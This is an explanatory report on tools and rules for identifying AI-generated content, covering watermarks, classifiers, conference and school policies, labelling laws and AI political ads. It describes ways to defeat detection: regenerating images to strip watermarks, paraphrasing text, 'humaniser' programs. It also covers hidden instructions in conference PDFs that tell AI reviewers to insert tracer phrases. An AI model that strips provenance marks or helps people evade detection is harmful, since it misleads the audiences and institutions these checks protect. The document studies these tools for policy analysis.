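Signed metadata is a record attached to a file. Under C2PA, the main industry standard, a camera or program records what it did, such as taking a photo or generating a picture. It computes a hash, a short number that depends on the file's content, and signs the record and the hash with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and if someone has altered the picture, the hash no longer matches.

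The record is easy to lose. A screenshot copies the picture but not the record, and many platforms discard the record when processing uploads. In October 2025 the *Washington Post* posted an AI-made video with its record intact to eight platforms, and only YouTube gave viewers any sign of where it came from. A valid signature also doesn't prove that the record is true. Nikon revoked the certificates for one of its cameras in 2025 after a photographer got the camera to sign an image it had not taken.

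A watermark in an image or recording is a faint pattern in the pixels or sound that people don't notice. For its SynthID watermark, Google trained one neural network to add the pattern and another to recognise it after cropping or compression. This kind of watermark can survive a screenshot, but an attacker can remove it by adding noise to the picture and having a second AI model redraw it. In a 2024 competition, the winning team removed about 96% of the watermarks with little visible damage. Someone who runs a freely available image model on their own computer can often delete the code that adds the watermark.

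Text has no spare pixels, so a text watermark has to affect the choice of words. Kirchenbauer and colleagues at the University of Maryland published a widely used method in 2023:

1. Before choosing each token, the model uses a secret key and the previous token to split its vocabulary at random into a "green" half and a "red" half.
2. It slightly raises the probability of the green tokens.
3. A detector with the same key repeats the splits and counts the green tokens.

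An ordinary 200-token passage contains about 100 green tokens on average, with a standard deviation of √200 ÷ 2, or about 7. If the detector counts 140, that is (140 − 100) ÷ 7.07 = 5.7 standard deviations above the average, which would happen by chance about once in 130 million passages. A 50-token passage with the same 70% share of green tokens has 35, against an average of 25. About one ordinary passage in 300 would score that high, so the method is much less reliable on short texts. Paraphrasing or translating a text also weakens the watermark. Where only one word fits, as in much computer code, the model can do little to favour green tokens.

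OpenAI built a text watermark and did not release it. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2024 that the watermark was 99.9% effective on long enough passages, but that almost 30% of surveyed ChatGPT users said they would use the product less if it had a watermark and a rival's did not. OpenAI said it also worried about people rewording text with another model and about stigma for people who use AI because English is not their first language.

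Developers train a classifier on human and AI writing so that it can estimate, from features such as word choice, which of the two a new text resembles. This method doesn't require a hidden mark in the text.

| Tool | Whose cooperation it needs | An easy way to defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Signed metadata | Makers of cameras and software, and platforms | Take a screenshot |
| Image or audio watermark | AI developer | Redraw the picture with another model |
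| Text watermark | AI developer | Paraphrase or translate |
| Classifier | Nobody's | Reword the text with an evasion program |

### How accurate text classifiers have become

In January 2023 OpenAI released a classifier that caught 26% of AI-written text in the company's tests and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing. Current commercial classifiers do far better on easy cases. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), two of them, Pangram and GPTZero, made no errors on 200 human texts and 200 unedited AI texts. With a sample this small, a tool that wrongly flags 1.5% of human writing would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 200 human texts.

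In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) gave the same two products a harder test. They collected 642 abstracts of published papers and had an AI model either rewrite each abstract or write a new one from the article. They then ran the texts through a "humaniser", a program that rewords text to evade detectors.

| Text | Flagged by Pangram | Flagged by GPTZero |
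|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts, 2013–15 | 0% | 0% |
| Original abstracts, 2023–25 | 14.9% | 8.9% |
| 2023–25 abstracts that AI rewrote to improve the prose | 80.1% | 48.5% |
| New abstracts that AI wrote from 2023–25 articles | 97.3% | 85.1% |
| AI versions of 2023–25 abstracts after the humaniser | 3.4% | 3.9% |

Every flagged original from 2013–15 is a false positive, because today's language models did not exist then. Some researchers who published after 2023 probably used AI, so some flags on newer originals may be correct. Pangram flagged 27% of recent theology abstracts but 2% of recent chemistry abstracts, which could reflect different levels of AI use in the two fields or a bias in the tool.

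The results for edited text matter most for making rules. Many universities let students polish their own work with AI but forbid them to submit an essay that AI wrote. A classifier that flags both cannot enforce this rule. Karr and colleagues describe a "catch-22" in which an institution either bans all AI editing or punishes acceptable use while missing students who use a humaniser. They probably overstate the danger for students who only correct grammar, because they asked the model for better, more human-sounding prose. They recommend looking at drafts and revision histories, which can show how a student worked.

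Error rates also depend on how the user reads the results. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested GPTZero on essays from before ChatGPT's release. It found very few false positives when only the "AI" label counted as a detection, but about ten times as many when "mixed" labels and low-confidence results counted too. Results also vary by product. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), Pangram and GPTZero disagreed on 118 of 1,000 articles. Pangram classified 108 of those as AI, while GPTZero classified them as human.

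The evidence on people writing in a second language is older and weaker. In 2023 Liang and colleagues at Stanford ran seven detectors on 91 essays from an English test for foreign students. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of these essays as AI-generated, but made few errors on essays by American schoolchildren. Liang and colleagues attributed this to the foreign students' plainer vocabulary, which the detectors treated as a sign of AI. Pratama (2025) tested three detectors on research abstracts and found that errors still disproportionately affected non-native speakers.

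Neither result shows how the best current products perform on such writers' text, and Karr and colleagues did not test these writers separately. Their detectors gave higher scores to long and academic words, so plain vocabulary may no longer explain why these writers are flagged. But students who use AI to correct their English would still face the high flag rates for edited text.

### School bans on ChatGPT

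New York City's schools blocked ChatGPT on their devices and networks in January 2023, about five weeks after its release. A spokesperson cited harm to learning and doubts about the safety and accuracy of its answers. Teachers had no reliable way to identify AI essays, so the ban seems to fit the claim that poor detection leads to broader rules. The ease of blocking a website may also have contributed, although students could still use ChatGPT on their phones.

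The city reversed the ban that May, when detection was still poor. If a school had used OpenAI's classifier on 1,000 essays, 100 of them by AI, it would have caught 26 of those and wrongly flagged 81 of the 900 written by people. OpenAI withdrew the tool in July because of its low accuracy. David Banks, who ran the city's schools, explained the reversal by saying that "knee-jerk fear" had overlooked what AI could do for students and teachers. He had come to see more value in the legitimate uses, while his view of the school system's ability to detect the others had not changed.

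Vanderbilt University also responded to weak detection without banning AI. In August 2023 it switched off the software company Turnitin's AI detector. The university calculated that even at Turnitin's claimed false positive rate of 1%, the tool would have wrongly flagged about 750 of the 75,000 papers it checked in a year.

### arXiv's limits on review papers

arXiv is a website where researchers post papers, usually before peer review. On 31 October 2025 its computer science section announced in *Attention Authors* (2025) that review articles, which summarise earlier research, and position papers, which argue for a view, must first pass peer review at a journal or conference. arXiv said that AI had made papers without new results "fast and easy to write", as 404 Media reported, and that it was receiving hundreds of review articles a month. The Decoder described volunteer moderators struggling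 with the volume.

The announcement contained no figures on AI use. In *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, Elazar and Antoniak (2026) ran two detection methods on titles and abstracts from 2023 to 2025. After correcting for false positives, they estimated that AI had written 21.4% of computer science reviews and 14.0% of other papers. But there were so many more of the other papers that they included almost six times as many AI-written ones. On these estimates, the rule covers only about one in seven AI-written papers, and people wrote almost four in five of the reviews it covers.

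The rule also burdens some fields more than others. Reviews and position papers make up about 49% of the Computers and Society category but only 2% of computer vision. 404 Media corrected its first report to say that the ban was narrow, whereas Elazar and Antoniak call it a blanket restriction. Both descriptions are reasonable, since the rule covers only a few kinds of paper but applies to every unpublished paper of those kinds.

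A better detector, Pangram, was available, and it produced no false positives on the papers from 2020 to 2022 that Elazar and Antoniak used as a check. But arXiv complained about the quality of the reviews it received, saying that most were little more than annotated bibliographies. It had no easy way to judge quality, so it used peer review as a proxy. This supports the claim about blunt rules, but better detection of AI text would not have solved arXiv's problem, because a review can be good or useless whether or not AI helped write it.

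### Hidden instructions for peer reviewers

Organisers of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) found a more precise way to catch reviewers who paste a paper into a chatbot. They hid instructions in each paper's PDF for any AI model to include two phrases in its review. They drew each pair at random from a list of 170,000 phrases, so a human reviewer would almost never use both by accident.

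In *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues report that the method caught 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 reviewers. After a person had checked every case, ICML rejected 497 papers connected with those reviewers. The organisers used no general AI-text classifier, and the very low risk of a false accusation probably made such a severe penalty easier to defend. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the method may catch only the most careless reviewers, because anyone who knows about the instructions can remove them.

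ICML's rule was already fairly narrow. Reviewers could choose a policy that allowed some AI help, and the organisers assigned the no-AI policy only to people who had accepted it. ICML's *Intro LLM Policy* attributes this arrangement to discussions among the organisers and two surveys of past reviewers. The hidden phrases helped enforce the rule, but they were not the reason it was narrow.

Another AI conference, NeurIPS, used hidden instructions in 2026 to enforce a ban on uploading papers to chatbots. Its stated reason for the ban was confidentiality, so uploading a paper breaks the rule even if the review contains no AI text. According to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026), the computer scientist Sören Auer saw the instructions when he converted a paper to a Word file. He thought its authors were trying to manipulate him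 and at first rejected the paper. Another reviewer found the same instructions in all four of her papers. The phrases included "The claims of the paper", which a human reviewer might easily write, so a single phrase would be much weaker evidence than ICML's random pairs.

A third conference, ICLR, permits AI but requires disclosure. It rejects papers that use AI extensively without disclosure, and its organisers also look for false claims and invented references. An invented reference is evidence of careless work whether a person or an AI wrote it, so organisers can punish it without proving AI use.

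### Laws that require labels

The European Union, China and California all require companies to mark AI content. Each law combines a hidden mark that software can read with some kind of visible label.

| | EU AI Act | China's labelling measures | California's AI Transparency Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 2 August 2026 (2 December for marking by systems already on sale) | 1 September 2025 | 2 August 2026 |
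| Hidden mark | Audio, images, video and text | Audio, images, video and text | Audio, images and video from services with over a million monthly users |
| Visible label | Deepfakes and some text on public matters | Chatbot text, synthetic voices and other content that could confuse people | Service must offer users the option |
| Platforms' duties | None under the labelling article | Check uploads and label them | From January 2027, show any provenance record |

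The EU's visible label does not apply to text that a competent person has reviewed and taken editorial responsibility for. Under a voluntary code that the European Commission published in June, developers promise to provide a detection service and to put at least two kinds of hidden mark on most content, because no single technique is good enough. According to the law firm Paul Weiss' guide, *EU finalises transparency rules for AI-generated content*, the code exempts text under 200 tokens from watermarking and makes it optional to detect content after someone has stripped its marks, because the tools for that do not yet meet the Act's standards.

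Lawmakers passed these laws before the tools to carry them out were ready. Reuel, Soder and colleagues (2024) warned in *Position* that AI policies in Europe, the United States and China often relied on techniques that did not yet exist, and noted that AI content was hard to detect without a watermark. Lawmakers still allowed image generators but ordered companies to make AI content easier to recognise, which is now creating demand for better tools.

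China's measures allow for some uncertainty. If a file's metadata identifies it as AI-made, the platform must label it AI-made. If only the uploader declares it, the platform labels it as possibly AI-made, and if the platform only finds signs of AI, it labels the file as suspected. Wrongly labelling a post as suspected does less damage than wrongly deleting it, so platforms can use a less accurate detector for labelling. Users can also ask an AI service for content without a visible label if they accept responsibility for labelling it and the service keeps a record for at least six months.

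Evidence of compliance is limited. About 190 organisations had signed the EU code by 31 July, but signing is only a promise to comply, and Faegre Drinker (2026), another law firm, stresses that it does not protect a company from investigation. Before the rules applied, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025) examined 50 widely used image generators and found adequate watermarking in only 38%. The grace period for existing systems ended on 2 December, so it is too early to tell whether that has changed. EU fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

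In China, large platforms such as WeChat and Douyin introduced labelling features when the rules took effect. In February 2026 the internet regulator said it had acted against more than 13,000 accounts and removed over 540,000 items in a campaign against misleading, unlabelled AI content. These figures are evidence of enforcement, but they don't measure what share of AI content carries a label. California's law requires each service to offer a free detection tool, but the tool only has to recognise that service's own output, so a person checking an unfamiliar picture might have to try several tools.

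### Bans on non-consensual sexual images

Some laws define the harm directly, which avoids having to prove that AI was used. The US TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, whether the images are real or realistic forgeries. It covers forgeries made with ordinary editing software as well as those made with AI. Since May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid complaint.

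Software can't detect from a picture whether the person in it agreed to its publication, but that person can report that they didn't. Such complaints can be false, and civil liberties groups object that a platform with 48 hours to act may delete lawful pictures without checking.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act to ban AI systems that make child abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban took effect on 2 December. Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps* (2026) explains that it covers both systems built for this purpose and those sold without reasonable safety measures against it. AlgorithmWatch (2026), a campaign group that supported the ban, argued that earlier EU law mainly addressed the spread of such images on platforms rather than their creation. The political pressure for the ban followed a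 scandal around the start of 2026, when people used xAI's chatbot Grok to undress women in photographs. Outrage at this harm explains the ban better than any improvement in detection does.

The European ban is written narrowly, but it may be broader in practice. An image generator cannot verify consent, and a user can lie about it. A cautious developer may therefore block every realistic nude picture of a real person, even when that person consents. Anthropic faced a similar problem in June. It could not check its users' nationality, so it shut out everyone.

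### AI advertisements in the 2026 midterms

The American midterm elections show how much a disclosure rule can do when officials cannot reliably detect violations. No federal law requires political advertisements to disclose their use of AI. According to the law firm Wiley's *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026), more than 30 states have laws on AI-made media that cover these advertisements. The most common requirement is a disclaimer, but some states prohibit certain deepfakes altogether.

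By 11 October, the Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, had found 220 campaign videos made at least partly with AI. More than 70% had no disclaimer, Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*. Spending on these videos had reached $137 million, up from less than $50,000 in 2024. Deck (2026) gives a final total of $187 million in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*.

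Many of the advertisements ran where no law required a disclaimer, so one without a disclaimer was not necessarily illegal. Ridout and Franz (2026), in *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, blame the patchwork of state laws for the missing disclosures. The sample therefore shows how often advertisements carried disclaimers under differing rules, but not how often campaigns broke those rules.

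The true share of undisclosed advertisements is probably higher than 70%. Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) explains that researchers searched for disclaimers, followed news reports and watched for AI visuals themselves. Advertisements with disclaimers are easier to find this way, because those without them are counted only if someone notices the AI. If 154 of the 220 videos had no disclaimer and the researchers missed another 100 like them, the undisclosed share would be 254 out of 320, or 79%.

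Officials face the same difficulty, so they are most likely to catch conspicuous cases and much less likely to catch a campaign that uses AI for a realistic crowd scene. Oregon is investigating whether Jonathan Lockwood, who lost a Republican congressional primary, broke a disclosure law with a series of AI videos on social media. OPB calls him a test case for the two-year-old law.

Disclaimers may also do little to help viewers. One deepfake of James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, had a label in small, faint type in the corner. Hany Farid, the computer scientist who helped develop PhotoDNA, told KEYT that he missed it on first viewing. Another advertisement, from the campaign of his Republican opponent, Ken Paxton, showed an AI-made Talarico writing in a Bible with a crayon and delivering an invented speech. Viewers would learn from a label that AI had made the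 scene, but not which opinions in it were really Talarico's.

Free speech law is another reason states tend to require labels instead of banning deceptive advertisements. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down a California law against deceptive AI election content, ruling that it violated the First Amendment. Courts would have to protect political satire and exaggeration even if officials could identify every deepfake.

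### Is labelling everything a blanket rule?

The duty to add hidden marks is a blanket rule, so a European image generator must mark a birthday card as well as a forged photograph of a riot. But the burden is light because the rule doesn't stop anyone from making or sharing either picture. The visible label requirement is narrower, but it still covers some content not meant to deceive. Under the Commission's guidelines, a realistic digital replica of an actor can count as a deepfake, although artistic works need only a discreet disclosure.

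Poor detection explains part of this breadth. Whether a picture deceives people often depends on its caption and audience, and an image generator has no access to either when it makes the picture. The Commission's guidelines do exclude source code, single words and other output that poses no risk of deception, so officials narrowed the duty where they could rule out deception from the type of content alone.

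The Commission also gives a reason for labels that has nothing to do with detection. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that Europeans "have a right to know" whether AI made or altered what they see, hear or read (statement reproduced by ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026). Someone who believes in that right would want harmless content labelled too, even if a detector could identify every deceptive picture. Kovalchuk (2026), in *Can the EU AI Act's Transparency Rules Strengthen Democratic Resilience?*, supports the rules but argues that they cannot by themselves deal with foreign interference or political division.

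Labelling harmless content as AI-generated can make people doubt it. Altay and Gilardi (2024) showed nearly 5,000 people in the United States and Britain news headlines, some of them labelled as AI-generated. People rated labelled headlines as less accurate even when they were true or a person had written them. A label that warned only of falsehood would avoid this effect on true headlines, but someone would first have to check the facts, which none of the four provenance tools can do.
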